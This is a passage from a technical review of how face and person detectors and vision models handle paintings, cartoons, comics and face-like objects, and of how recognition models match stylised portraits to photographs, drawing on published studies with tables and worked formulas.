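The best number of layers to freeze may differ between detectors. It ranged from zero to three in the settings that Westlake and colleagues selected for their three networks, one of which had 13 convolutional layers and the others five. They thought that chance variation in training could explain some of the spread. *A Method for Animating Children's Drawings of the Human Figure* (2023) describes a detector whose entire backbone, which computes the feature maps, was left unchanged after training on photographs. Only the head, the last part, was trained on drawings. The later layers of the backbone can evidently help detect a child's drawing of a person once a new head weighs their output differently.

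Westlake and colleagues also tested how much layout matters. Their network divides each candidate region into a grid and records the strongest responses in each cell. They replaced the grid with a single cell, so that the network still recorded which patterns occurred in the region but not where. Even with retraining on art, the AP of their best network fell from 59% to 40%, below the 43% it reached with the grid intact and no retraining on art. A detector that uses layout well should therefore handle a change of style better, though the comparison would be stronger with the same test on photographs, where losing the layout may reduce AP just as much.

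### People in paintings

The most careful tests on paintings measure how well detectors find whole people. A detector can find a person by the shoulders or legs, so the results don't show how well it finds faces, but they do show how detection changes as pictures become less lifelike.

Ginosar, Haas and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting People in Cubist Art*, used 218 paintings by Picasso, from realistic portraits to figures broken into scattered pieces. Eighteen participants each drew boxes around the people in 146 of the paintings, and the researchers used the median of these boxes as the correct answer. They then tested four person detectors, all trained on photographs, on the paintings. The best was the deformable part model (DPM), an older method based on edge directions that finds body parts and allows their relative positions to vary. Its average precision was 38% on the paintings,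 compared with 41% on photographs.

The two numbers are closer than they should be, for two reasons that Ginosar and colleagues acknowledge. A human figure fills much of the canvas in most of these paintings, so a carelessly placed box may still overlap it by half and count as correct, and many of the photographs contain nobody. The change in accuracy with abstraction is more informative. People and detectors both did worse on the more abstract paintings, which participants rated on a scale from 1 (very lifelike) to 5 (not at all lifelike). The two detectors that look for separate parts declined gradually, much as people did, while a detector that compares the whole figure with one rigid template failed as soon as the paintings stopped being very lifelike. R-CNN, the only neural network in the test, did worse than DPM, although it was far ahead on photographs. Ginosar and colleagues suspected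 that R-CNN had adapted too closely to photographs.

Westlake and colleagues tested that suspicion on a wider range of art. Their collection, People-Art, contains photographs, cartoons and pictures from 41 art movements. They trained one copy of each of three neural networks, of increasing size, on photographs and another copy on People-Art. They then tested both copies on 1,088 people in other People-Art pictures and on the Picasso paintings. YOLO, a network of a different design, was trained only on photographs.

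| Network | People-Art, trained on photographs | People-Art, trained on art | Picasso, trained on photographs | Picasso, trained on art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 36% | 46% | 29% | 45% |
| VGG1024 | 36% | 51% | 37% | 44% |
| VGG16 | 43% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| YOLO | 45% | not tested | 53% | not tested |

Training on art improved every network that received it by 10 to 16 points on People-Art. But YOLO did best on the Picassos without training on any paintings, so a detector's design can matter as much as its training pictures. YOLO processes the whole picture at once, which Westlake and colleagues believed makes it more robust to abstraction. It was also trained on a different set of photographs from the other networks, so its design may not fully explain its result.

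By default, the training software took its background examples only from regions that partly overlapped a person. Westlake and colleagues added regions that contained no part of a person, including animals and scenes without people, which raised the AP of the three networks by 4 to 9 points on the pictures used to choose their settings. A detector trained on photographs has no painted backgrounds among its training examples, which probably accounts for some of its false positives on art.

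Fewer figures are available for faces in paintings. *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children’s Books* (Szasz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which MTCNN, the early neural face detector that Jha and colleagues used on caricatures, found 75% of the faces in a sample of artworks. Conventional historical portraits should be easier than the average painting because their shading and proportions are close to those of a photograph. Westlake and colleagues mention an earlier project in which an ordinary face detector worked on paintings, most of them close to photographic in style, but add that nobody had checked it on more abstract work. Portraits with extreme contrasts of light and dark raise a further problem, which is discussed with faces in shadow.

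### Faces in cartoons, comics and picture books

Caricatures are fairly easy for neural detectors. In the test by Jha and colleagues, MTCNN's success rate was 78%, rising to 84% when they used only faces seen from the front. Caricatures exaggerate the features of real people but usually keep the structure of a human face, which characters in comics and animation often lack.

Neural detectors for cartoon and comic faces are usually tested on three collections. *Cartoon Face Recognition* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced iCartoonFace, which was collected from comic books, videos and websites. Its detection set has 60,000 pictures with 109,810 labelled faces. Manga109 has 21,142 images from 109 Japanese comic books, almost all in black and white. DCM772 has 772 pages from American comics of the 1930s to 1950s.

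Topal, Yuret and Sezgin (2023), in *Domain-Adaptive Self-Supervised Face & Body Detection in Drawings*, used all three datasets. As a starting point for their own method, they trained YOLOX, a newer relative of YOLO, on photographs from WIDER FACE and a general collection called COCO, then ran it on the drawings without further training. According to the supplement to their 2022 preprint, its AP for faces was 33.0% on iCartoonFace, 40.4% on Manga109 and 59.6% on DCM772. Each figure is the average of five training runs, which typically differed from it by two to four points. The DCM772 figure is less certain because the same table lists it for two other models, which may be a copying error.

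These scores are much lower than the 78% for caricatures, but the two measures are different. Jha and colleagues counted the pictures in which the detector found a face, and nearly every picture contained one. AP also falls when the detector gives a false positive a higher confidence score than a real face, and a comic page has many more places for false positives than a portrait of one celebrity. The drawings in iCartoonFace and Manga109 also look less like photographs than the caricatures do. Both differences must contribute to the lower scores, but the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

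The photograph-trained detector did badly mainly because of its training, not because the drawings are unusually hard for any method to detect. Zheng and colleagues trained another neural detector, RetinaNet, on a mixture of cartoon and photographed faces, and it reached 89% on iCartoonFace.

Szasz and colleagues ran Google Vision's commercial face detector on children's books that had won Newbery or Caldecott awards, and compared it with two detectors they had trained on drawings using Google's tools. One was trained on iCartoonFace, and the other on 5,403 faces that the team had labelled in children's books, including those of animals that behave like people. Google Vision detected 2,957 faces, the detector trained on cartoons 17,657, and the one trained on picture books 22,198. In a small sample of Caldecott books, Google Vision detected 8 faces, the cartoon detector 389, and the picture-book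 detector 510.

These counts include mistaken reports as well as correct ones. The paper gives the picture-book detector's advantage over Google Vision as 2.5 times in one place and 5.5 times in another, but its totals give 7.5 times. On separate labelled pages, 93.4% of the picture-book detector's reports were correct, and it found 76.8% of the faces. If it did equally well throughout the award-winning books, they contain about 27,000 faces, and Google Vision found at most 11% of them. This rough estimate includes the faces of animal characters, which Google's developers may never have wanted to detect. Google Vision also uses a threshold set for its customers' photographs. Many drawn faces may have scored just below it, and an average precision (AP) score would have given the detector some credit for those.

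### Which drawings cause the most trouble

A profile has one visible eye, and in a drawing the forehead, nose, lips and chin may be a single line. Duntemann's camera never detected one. Neural detectors have an advantage because WIDER FACE includes faces turned well away from the camera, and the evidence that they fail on drawn profiles is weaker than one might expect. In the test by Jha and colleagues, restricting the pictures to frontal faces cut the share in which MTCNN also marked a wrong region from 12.8% to 4.9%, but didn't reduce the share of missed faces. Training on cartoons may not help much with profiles, since only about 8% of a sample of 10,000 faces from iCartoonFace are turned by more than 60 degrees.

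Animals cause both false positives and missed detections. Some of the false positives that Westlake and colleagues found were mammals, which have faces and bodies as people do. A comics archive would want its detector to find animal characters, but a detector trained on WIDER FACE has had only human faces as positive examples. Topal and colleagues knew of no collection with labelled animal faces, so they tried labelling the animals in ordinary photographs as bodies. This raised the AP for bodies on the American comics from 62.9% to 65.5%. The scores for faces also rose, by less than three points on each of the three collections.

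Extreme proportions can run up against the detector's geometry as well as its features. RetinaFace starts from square anchors, which suit real faces because these are at most about one and a half times as long in one direction as in the other. Suppose a cartoon head is $r$ times as wide as it is high. The square that fits it best has a side of $\sqrt{r}$ times the height, and their intersection over union is

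$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{2r-\sqrt{r}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{r}-1}$$

This overlap is 0.69 for $r = 1.5$ and 0.55 for $r = 2$. At $r = 2.25$ it falls to 0.5, the threshold above which an anchor counts as a face in training. Adding wider heads to the training set would therefore not give the detector positive examples unless the engineers also changed the shape of the anchors. A trained detector can still stretch a square box to fit a wide head, but only if the head scores high enough. YOLOX, the detector that Topal and colleagues used, has no anchors and so avoids this limit.

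Very sparse drawings should be hard for neural detectors because a few thin lines on white paper leave most feature maps nearly empty. The low score on Manga109 is consistent with this. But manga pages also differ from photographs in having no colour and a lot of lettering and hatching, and none of these studies varied only the number of lines.

### Retraining on drawings

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on many labelled drawings, as Zheng and colleagues did. But labelling is expensive, and a small set may not be enough. Szasz and colleagues cite a comics detector that had 3,375 labelled faces but found only about half the faces in its test. Topal and colleagues developed a three-stage method meant to need fewer labels.

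The first stage uses style-transfer programs, which repaint a photograph in the manner of a given artist or studio, to turn WIDER FACE and COCO into imitation drawings in 11 styles, including those of Monet, Van Gogh and several Japanese animators. Repainting leaves each face where it was, so the original boxes still fit and nobody has to label anything. A detector trained on these pictures then goes into the second stage, which uses real drawings without labels. These are nearly 400,000 comic book pages, about half from current American and European series and half from older comics, plus the pictures from the test collections with their labels left out.

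1. Make two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student.
2. Give the teacher an unlabelled drawing. Keep its most confident detections, remove duplicates, and treat the remaining boxes as if a person had drawn them.
3. Give the student the same drawing with added noise, changed colours and parts cropped away, and train it to produce the teacher's boxes.
4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's: $T \leftarrow dT + (1-d)S$, with $d = 0.9996$.
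5. After every 500 rounds, replace the student's weights with the teacher's.

The student gets the harder version of each drawing, so it has to learn features that survive the changes. The teacher changes slowly. After 500 rounds, $0.9996^{500}$, or about 82%, of its weights' starting value remains, and the other 18% comes from the student. This averaging smooths out the student's mistakes, but the student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. To limit this, the training software skips boxes for which one network's confidence is above 0.5 and the other's is below. If the teacher misses a face that the student finds, for instance, the student receives no penalty for finding it. The regular replacement in step 5 addresses the same problem, because without it the student deteriorated after a while and made the teacher worse too.

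In the third stage, Topal and colleagues trained the detector on labelled drawings from one collection at a time. The table gives the AP for faces after each stage.

| Training | iCartoonFace | Manga109 | DCM772 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 33.0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Photographs repainted in 11 styles | 42.5% | 54.7% | 69.9% |
| Then unlabelled drawings | 49.2% | 69.3% | 82.5% |
| Then 64 labelled drawings | 65.5% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
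| Or all the labelled drawings | 87.8% | 87.9% | 75.9% |

Without any human-labelled drawings, the method raised the AP by 29 points on manga and 23 on the American comics. However, the imitation drawings included Japanese animation styles, and the unlabelled pictures included pages from Manga109 itself. Topal and colleagues didn't measure how much this overlap helped, so it is unclear how well the method would work on styles absent from both sets. Adding 64 labelled pictures raised the AP by a further 11 points on manga and 16 on iCartoonFace.

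Unlike with the other collections, training on DCM772's labelled pages lowered the score for faces, even when the team used all of them. The collection is small, so the detector may have adapted to peculiarities of a few hundred pages. Problems with the face labels may also have contributed, since the score for whole bodies on the same comics rose as expected, from 77.9% to 84.9%.

Topal and colleagues believe that a mixture of styles makes the detector rely more on shape and less on texture, which would agree with what Geirhos and colleagues found for objects. Their figures support this only in part. On iCartoonFace, a single cartoon style reached an AP of 42.2%, almost as much as all 11 styles together. On the American comics, the same style was no better than plain photographs, while the mixture added ten points. Some styles lowered the score. Photographs repainted in the manner of Monet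 gave 26.3% on iCartoonFace, compared with 33.0% for unaltered ones, and the team attributes such results to a loss of fine detail in the repainted pictures. The first stage still helped. When the team began the second stage with a detector trained on unaltered photographs, the scores on iCartoonFace and Manga109 ended up about seven points lower, because the teacher passed on more mistakes.

The first two stages help less when more labelled pictures are available. Averaged over six collections of drawings, a detector that learned from 64 labelled pictures had an AP of 47.8% if it started from random weights and 71.1% if it had been through both stages. With all the labelled pictures, the figures were 80.6% and 82.8%. The method could save months of work for a publisher with a large unlabelled archive, but it makes little difference once there are tens of thousands of labelled drawings in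 the right style.

Labelled training images in the right style are often unavailable. About three quarters of iCartoonFace comes from Asian productions, Manga109 is entirely Japanese, and DCM772 covers a few decades of American comics. Topal and colleagues found hardly any labelled examples of present-day Western comics. A detector trained on one kind of drawing also tends to work less well on another. When Szasz and colleagues ran their detectors on children's books, the one trained on iCartoonFace reported fewer faces than the one trained on picture books but produced more false positives.

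## Whether detectors see faces in objects and patterns

Pareidolia is seeing a face in an object or pattern that is not one, such as a socket, a cloud or the front of a car. In measurements, face detectors reject nearly all the objects in which people see faces, although errors like the patch of fabric on Aldrin's sleeve seem to support the common claim that software sees them too. Some more general vision models do label such objects as human, but several of them give the same label even when the face-like arrangement has been removed from the picture.

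### What people see

In 1994 Diana Duyser, a jewellery designer in Florida, saw what she believed to be the Virgin Mary in a grilled cheese sandwich, which she later auctioned for $28,000, as MIT's *AI pareidolia* (2024) recounts. Healthy people often have such experiences, though psychiatrists once took them for an early symptom of psychosis. Children have them by the age of three to five, and they become more common until late adulthood, according to *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*.

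When people expect to find faces or letters in images of pure visual noise, they report them in about a third of the images, according to *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026). People also differ in how face-like they find the same object. In *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, Villani and Maiello (2026) showed seven observers 75 face-like objects and 25 other pictures, and the observers rated how face-like each object was. The average correlation between two observers' ratings was 0.70, so they largely but not completely agreed. There is therefore no exact list of face-like objects to test software against.

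People who see a face in an electrical socket still know that it is a socket. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) reanalysed brain recordings from 22 people who had looked at real faces, face-like objects and ordinary objects of the same kinds. The similarity between responses to face-like objects and responses to real faces peaked 165 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The similarity between responses to face-like objects and responses to ordinary objects peaked at 255 milliseconds and was much stronger. The brain seems to register something face-like first and then group it with ordinary objects.

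### Five thousand face-like objects

*Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of face detectors. The researchers searched a huge collection of web pictures for phrases such as "accidental faces" and removed any picture with a real human or animal face. One annotator drew boxes around the face-like regions in five thousand pictures and recorded what each region resembled, and the researchers checked the results. The annotator judged only 47% of the faces to be accidental. Many of the others may be closer to deliberate depictions, like the drawings in the previous section.

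Hamilton and colleagues ran two versions of RetinaFace on these pictures, one with a small backbone (MobileNet) and one with a larger one (ResNet50). They then trained copies of each for ten more rounds, replacing 90% of the usual photographs with pictures of another kind. As a control, they trained one copy on more photographs of people. The table gives the AP on face-like objects.

| Further training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
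|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Face-like objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal faces and face-like objects | 36.4% | 31.7% |

A detector trained on photographs of people does very badly at finding the faces that people see in objects such as sockets. It does much worse than the photograph-trained detector that Topal and colleagues ran on drawings. The training pictures probably explain part of the gap, because their backgrounds contain many cups, windows and car fronts but few drawings. RetinaFace's training concentrates on difficult background boxes, and a cup is more likely to be among them if it resembles a face. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

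Training on animal faces helped more than anything except training on the face-like objects themselves. Hamilton and colleagues also tried training on distorted photographs of people. Fog, motion blur, random noise and a filter that keeps only edges helped slightly, but most other distortions didn't help. They report that training on animal faces closes about half the gap between a detector trained on people and one trained on face-like objects. That is right for ResNet50, but the figures in their table give only 29% for MobileNet.

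Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in things partly because their ancestors needed to notice animals, including predators. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a detector trained to accept a wider range of faces also detects faces in more objects. The size of the faces may also have contributed to the gain, because each animal face was clear enough for people to mark nine points on it, while many of the faces in the WIDER FACE photographs are tiny. The evolutionary argument also relies on a finding that rhesus macaques look longer at face-like objects than at others. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* describes the evidence from other animals as mixed, with more recent work suggesting that only humans see faces in objects.

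A detector behaves more like a person after it is trained on face-like objects. Villani and Maiello tested two such versions of RetinaFace on the pictures they had shown to their observers. Both the detectors' confidence and the observers' success in finding the faces were lower for objects that Hamilton's annotator had marked as hard than for those marked as easy. But people can see a face in a socket without being trained on thousands of labelled examples, which is how the detectors learned this behaviour.

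The gap between people and software extends beyond faces. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) ran two general recognition models, CLIP and OneFormer, on 250 cloud segments. Neither model found an animal in any of them, including a cloud where 60% of the people surveyed saw the sheep or horse that the researchers' own method had predicted.

### Why faces appear in some patterns and not others

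People see faces in some stains and clouds but rarely in a plain wall or a gravel path. Hamilton and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a face consists of four regions, one each for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. A random pattern contains features of these four kinds, each occurring on average $\lambda$ times per region, independently of the others. The pattern counts as a face if every region contains exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three.

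Under these assumptions, the number of features of one kind in a region follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of finding exactly $n$ is $\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}/n!$. The chance of one correct feature is $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, and the chance that a given wrong kind is absent is $e^{-\lambda}$. For one region, this gives

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda} \times \left(e^{-\lambda}\right)^3 = \lambda e^{-4\lambda}$$

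and for all four regions

$$P = \left(\lambda e^{-4\lambda}\right)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

To find the peak, take the logarithm, $4\ln\lambda - 16\lambda$, and set its derivative to zero. Then $4/\lambda = 16$, so $\lambda = 0.25$. (The paper's general formula omits the factor $e^{-\lambda}$ that belongs to the one correct feature, which would make the exponent 12 instead of 16. Its formula for the four-region case is correct.)

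| $\lambda$ | Average number of features of any kind in a region | Chance of a face at one position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 in 356,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 8.9 million |

At the peak, each region contains one feature on average. Plainer patterns usually lack an eye or a mouth, and busier ones usually contain something extra that spoils the face. Even at the peak, the chance of a face at any one position and size is low, but a picture has many positions and sizes at which one could appear.

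To test for such a peak, Hamilton and colleagues showed 14 people images of random noise and asked how many faces they saw in each, from zero to nine. The images ranged from a few soft blobs to fine grain, depending on the width of a filter that determined how much fine detail remained. Each person saw 90 images three times, and the average count was highest at a filter width of 16. Every participant's count peaked at or near that width, although some reported far fewer faces than others. Participants still took time over the finest grain, so they hadn't simply given up on it.

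The retrained detectors and a Viola–Jones detector also reported the most faces in images of medium complexity. For the retrained detectors, the researchers counted every report with a confidence score above 10%. That threshold is low, so the result doesn't imply that a camera's detector would find faces in noise.

The peak is only weak evidence for the four-region model. Hamilton and colleagues also describe a model that compares the whole image with a template, without treating the eyes and mouth separately, and it predicts a peak too. Almost any method that looks for dark and light areas of a certain size should produce one, because very smooth noise has nothing as small as an eye, and the grains in very fine noise average out to grey over an eye-sized area.

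### Which training makes a network respond like a person

Unlike Hamilton and colleagues, Gupta and Dobs varied the task rather than the training pictures. They compared the brain recordings described above with five networks of the same design. The full training set had 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object.

| Training task | Peak correlation with brain recordings | Share of the eye area that supported the answer "face" |
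|---|---|---|
| Identify people and classify objects | 0.13 | 72% |
| Classify objects | 0.14 | 42% |
| Classify objects and detect faces | 0.13 | 52% |
| Identify people | 0.08 | 46% |
| Identify people and detect objects | 0.07 | 48% |

The three networks that had learned to classify objects matched the brain recordings better than the other two. Also learning to identify people made no difference to the match, though Gupta and Dobs had expected it to.

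A network's training affected which parts of an object it used. Gupta and Dobs gave each network a new final stage that sorted pictures into faces and objects, then covered one part of each face-like object at a time and recorded how the answer changed. Only the network that had learned both to identify people and to classify objects relied clearly more on the "eyes" for the answer "face" than for the answer "object". Earlier research had found that people rely on the "eyes" too. Three of the other networks relied on the "mouth", so they weren't ignoring the face-like parts altogether.

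Gupta and Dobs concluded that human-like pareidolia may be a by-product of learning both to tell people apart and to sort objects. The experiment used only 32 face-like objects, and the correlations with brain activity were small for all five networks. Still, the idea fits the poor scores of RetinaFace, which learns only to separate faces from background.

Networks trained on objects respond somewhat more to face-like objects than to ordinary ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, took five such networks and retrained only the last layer to separate faces from objects. The networks labelled 13% to 20% of 300 face-like pictures as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. These rates are far higher than a face detector's, but the networks had to give each whole picture one of two labels, and they still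 labelled at least four in five of the face-like pictures as objects. The ordinary objects also came from a different collection, which may explain some of the gap between them and the face-like pictures.

### What the 1% acceptance rate measures

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, cut out the main face-like region from each of Hamilton's pictures and ran RetinaFace on 4,522 of these regions. It detected a face in 51 (1.1%). Natsume and colleagues found almost the same rate, 1.06%, with a Viola–Jones detector on a different set of face-like objects. RetinaFace's few detections followed human judgement to some degree. It detected a face in 2.5% of the regions that the annotator had described as human-like, compared with 0.7% of the rest, and in 1.5% of those marked as easy to spot, compared with 0.2% of those marked as hard.

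Chen and colleagues also ran YOLOv8, a general object detector, which detected a person in 8.6% of the regions. In a subset of 400 pictures, however, it detected a person about as often in the face-like regions (6.25%) as in background crops from the same pictures (6.5%), so its detections had little to do with the face-like arrangement.

The 1.1% acceptance rate and Hamilton's AP figures of 7.9% and 2.8% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The acceptance rate depends on a single threshold, whereas a face-like object with a low score can still raise AP if few false positives score higher.

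Suppose a collection has 100 face-like objects. A detector scores one of them above its threshold and 13 below it, with one false positive ranked just ahead of each of the 13. It doesn't report the remaining 86. The detector therefore accepts 1% of the objects at that threshold, but its AP, which counts the unreported objects as zeros, is about 8%.

The tests differed in other ways too. Hamilton and colleagues gave RetinaFace whole pictures. It had to place a box correctly and could lose points for false positives elsewhere in the picture. Chen and colleagues used a different build of RetinaFace, gave it a crop with a narrow margin, and counted any face it returned, wherever the box was. Both figures are very low, but neither can be converted into the other.

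### Asking vision models what kind of face they see

Detectors can only report a face or nothing, but Chen and colleagues also tested six models that had to label each region "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" or "other". Three of them, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, are vision-language models, which generate text in reply to a picture and a written question. Two are versions of CLIP (ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14), which turns pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers and chooses the text closest to the picture. The last model, ViT-B/16, received no text and compared each region with the average of the other regions in each category.

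The main version of the test defined "human" as "a human face", so the label described the kind of face and didn't necessarily mean that a person was present. Chen and colleagues focused on 3,408 regions whose faces the annotator had described as something other than human. LLaVA-1.5 labelled 56% of these "human", Qwen2-VL 51%, and the larger CLIP 45%. The smaller CLIP labelled 15% this way, and SmolVLM and ViT-B/16 just under 5%. The human readings come mainly from one annotator, and another person might have found more of the faces human-like, which weakens the comparison with people.

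A high rate doesn't prove that a model responded to a face, so Chen and colleagues made three controls for each of 400 regions: a crop of the background in the same photograph, a patch of the region's average colour, and a copy of the region cut into an 8 by 8 grid with the tiles shuffled. Shuffling keeps the colours and textures but destroys the arrangement. If the arrangement produces the label "human", the models should choose it less often for all three controls. The table shows how often each model chose it, with photographs of real faces for comparison.

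| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Single colour | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 93.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% | 70.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% | not tested |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% | not tested |

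LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but of the two, only LLaVA-1.5 responded to the arrangement. SmolVLM also responded to it, although it rarely labelled anything except real faces "human". Qwen2-VL labelled every single-colour patch "human". When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 such patches in a few words, it described a person every time, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same label and the same kind of description when they supplied no picture. Because its default answer in this test was a person, its 51% for face-like regions is not evidence of pareidolia.

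Both versions of CLIP labelled the shuffled tiles "human" more often than anything else, and ViT-B/32 did so even more often than for real faces. CLIP has to pick the closest of five texts, however poor the match, and the text for "other" was "none of the above", which doesn't describe anything a picture could resemble. The tile edges weren't the main cause, because heavily blurred regions, which have no tiles, gave similar results. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) likewise concludes that models such as CLIP often struggle to distinguish real objects from look-alikes.

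### How the wording changes the answer

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the same pictures but described the categories differently. One version gave only the five names. Another added, for the vision-language models, that the picture might contain "a face-like pattern" and, for CLIP as well, widened "human" to include human-like face patterns. The table shows how often each model chose "human" for the face-like regions and, after the slash, for the single-colour patches.

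| Model | Names only | Defined as kinds of face | Face-like patterns included |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.0% / 12.0% | 59.0% / 0% | 96.2% / 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 8.8% / 0% | 51.2% / 100% | 80.5% / 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.0% / 0% | 4.8% / 0% | 6.0% / 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.5% / 43.2% | 18.8% / 31.0% | 7.8% / 3.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 58.8% / 87.8% | 43.8% / 86.8% | 16.5% / 27.8% |

Defining the categories as kinds of face raised the share of face-like objects that LLaVA-1.5 labelled "human" from 11% to 59%. The broadest wording raised it to 96%, but LLaVA-1.5 then also labelled every blank patch and nearly every background "human". A wider definition of "human" could justify that label for more face-like objects, but not for a plain patch of colour. Someone who tested only one of these wordings could conclude that LLaVA-1.5 sees faces in hardly any objects, in about half of them, or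 everywhere.

CLIP's results depended most on how the "other" category was described. Chen and colleagues replaced "none of the above" with descriptions of visible things, such as a texture or a household object without a face, and used four texts for every category. ViT-B/32 then labelled 36% of the face-like regions "human", along with 22% of the shuffled ones and none of the single-colour patches. The larger CLIP model's results changed in the same direction, although it still labelled 58% of the regions "human" after a different kind of scrambling that leaves no tile edges. The new texts also mentioned face illusions and face-like patterns in objects, so they changed more than the description of "other".

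The six models in this study are small enough that Chen and colleagues ran them all on a laptop, and they are far from the newest. CLIP dates from 2021 and Qwen2-VL from 2024. SmolVLM and Qwen2-VL are about the same size but behaved in opposite ways, so size alone doesn't determine the result. Still, the percentages may not hold for larger systems. One of the faults does occur in larger systems. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports on a Stanford study in which GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described in detail images that nobody had supplied, though that study wasn't about face-like objects.

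In an informal test of a larger model on face-like objects, the blogger altunenes asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the three most prominent objects in a handful of pictures. It named a face in a tangle of server cables, a church front and an electrical component only when the pictures were blurred, and described cables, architecture and machine parts when they were sharp. It named a face in every version of a fourth picture, which showed a round object with two distinct "eyes" and a "mouth". It also named a face in the sharp versions of two paintings in which an artist had arranged a landscape to form one.

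## Whether a stylised picture can be matched to a person

Recognition software can often match a stylised portrait to the right photograph, but less reliably than it matches two photographs. This is a separate task from detection, which finds a face without identifying the person. People can also match stylised faces to photographs. *Exemplar-Based 3D Portrait Stylization* (2021) reports a test in which 29 people saw 3D heads that a program had made from photographs and styled after various artworks. For each head, they chose from five photographs, which were the right one and four that the researchers had picked because they resembled it. They chose correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

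### How a recognition model compares two faces

Much of the research uses ArcFace, a recognition model from 2019. It learns by sorting photographs by person. Every person $c$ in the training set has a direction in the space of embeddings, and $\theta_c$ is the angle between that direction and the embedding of a given picture. For a picture of person $y$, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log\frac{e^{\alpha\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{\alpha\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{c\neq y}e^{\alpha\cos\theta_c}}$$

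which is small when the picture lies much closer to its own person's direction than to anyone else's. The constant $\alpha$ magnifies the differences. The margin $m$, often 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees, makes the task harder. A picture 60 degrees from the right direction has a cosine of 0.5, but training treats it as if it were 89 degrees away, with a cosine of only 0.02. The network therefore has to pack each person's pictures tightly together. Engineers then discard the training directions and use the network to compute embeddings for people it has never processed before.

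The match threshold comes from photographs too. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIFR*, measured it for one version of ArcFace on FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs. At a threshold of 0.216, ArcFace wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of different people. At 0.303, it wrongly matched one in 10,000. On another collection, VGGFace2, the threshold for one wrong match in 10,000 was 0.254.

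The invented example below uses embeddings of three numbers instead of 512. Each embedding has a length of 1, so the cosine between two of them is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to Anna's photograph on file |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's photograph on file | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 1 |
| Another photograph of Anna | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | 0.77 |
| Anime portrait of Anna | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.22 |
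| Photograph of Beth | (0.80, −0.48, 0.36) | 0.10 |

A detector might give the anime portrait a confidence score of 0.96, but the comparison does not use that score. The portrait's similarity to Anna is 0.22, so it matches her at the looser threshold but not at the stricter one.

The stylised picture's similarity to Beth's photograph is 0.21, so it is only slightly more similar to Anna's photograph than to a stranger's. A program that only ranks the people on file would still put Anna first. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the right person comes first, and it can stay high even when most pairs of images of the same person score below the threshold.

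### What stylisation changes

Alignment is the first step affected, because it can move and resize a face but can't change its proportions. Suppose a cartoonist draws the mouth 30 pixels below the eyes where a photograph would have 40. Enlarging the drawing by a third puts the mouth in the right place but leaves the eyes a third too far apart. Any scale in between misplaces both, so the network receives eyes and mouths in positions that were rare in its training images.

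Skin detail is often lost as well. *Identity-preserving Face Recovery from Portraits* (2018) describes three painting styles that distort and over-smooth the face so much that a program has more trouble reconstructing the original photograph than it does with other styles. Wrinkles, freckles and the shading around a nose help distinguish people, but ArcFace can't use them if the painter or stylising program has removed them.

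In *StyleID*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared views of each 3D head from 14 directions. ArcFace's average similarity was 0.83 for realistic heads and 0.44 for stylised ones, so its embeddings are less stable across views for stylised faces. A mismatch between photograph and drawing can't explain the drop, because both pictures in a pair had the same style.

This matters to researchers who use ArcFace to judge other software. For instance, Yu, Mallick and colleagues (2025) used it in *GenEAva* to check whether their avatar generator had reproduced real people from its training pictures. When such a check compares a cartoon with a photograph, a low similarity score is weak evidence that the two pictures show different people.

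### Caricatures

A caricaturist looks for the ways in which a face differs from the average and enlarges them. If $\mu$ is the average face and $x$ the sitter's, an evenly exaggerated caricature is

$$x' = \mu + k(x-\mu), \qquad k>1$$

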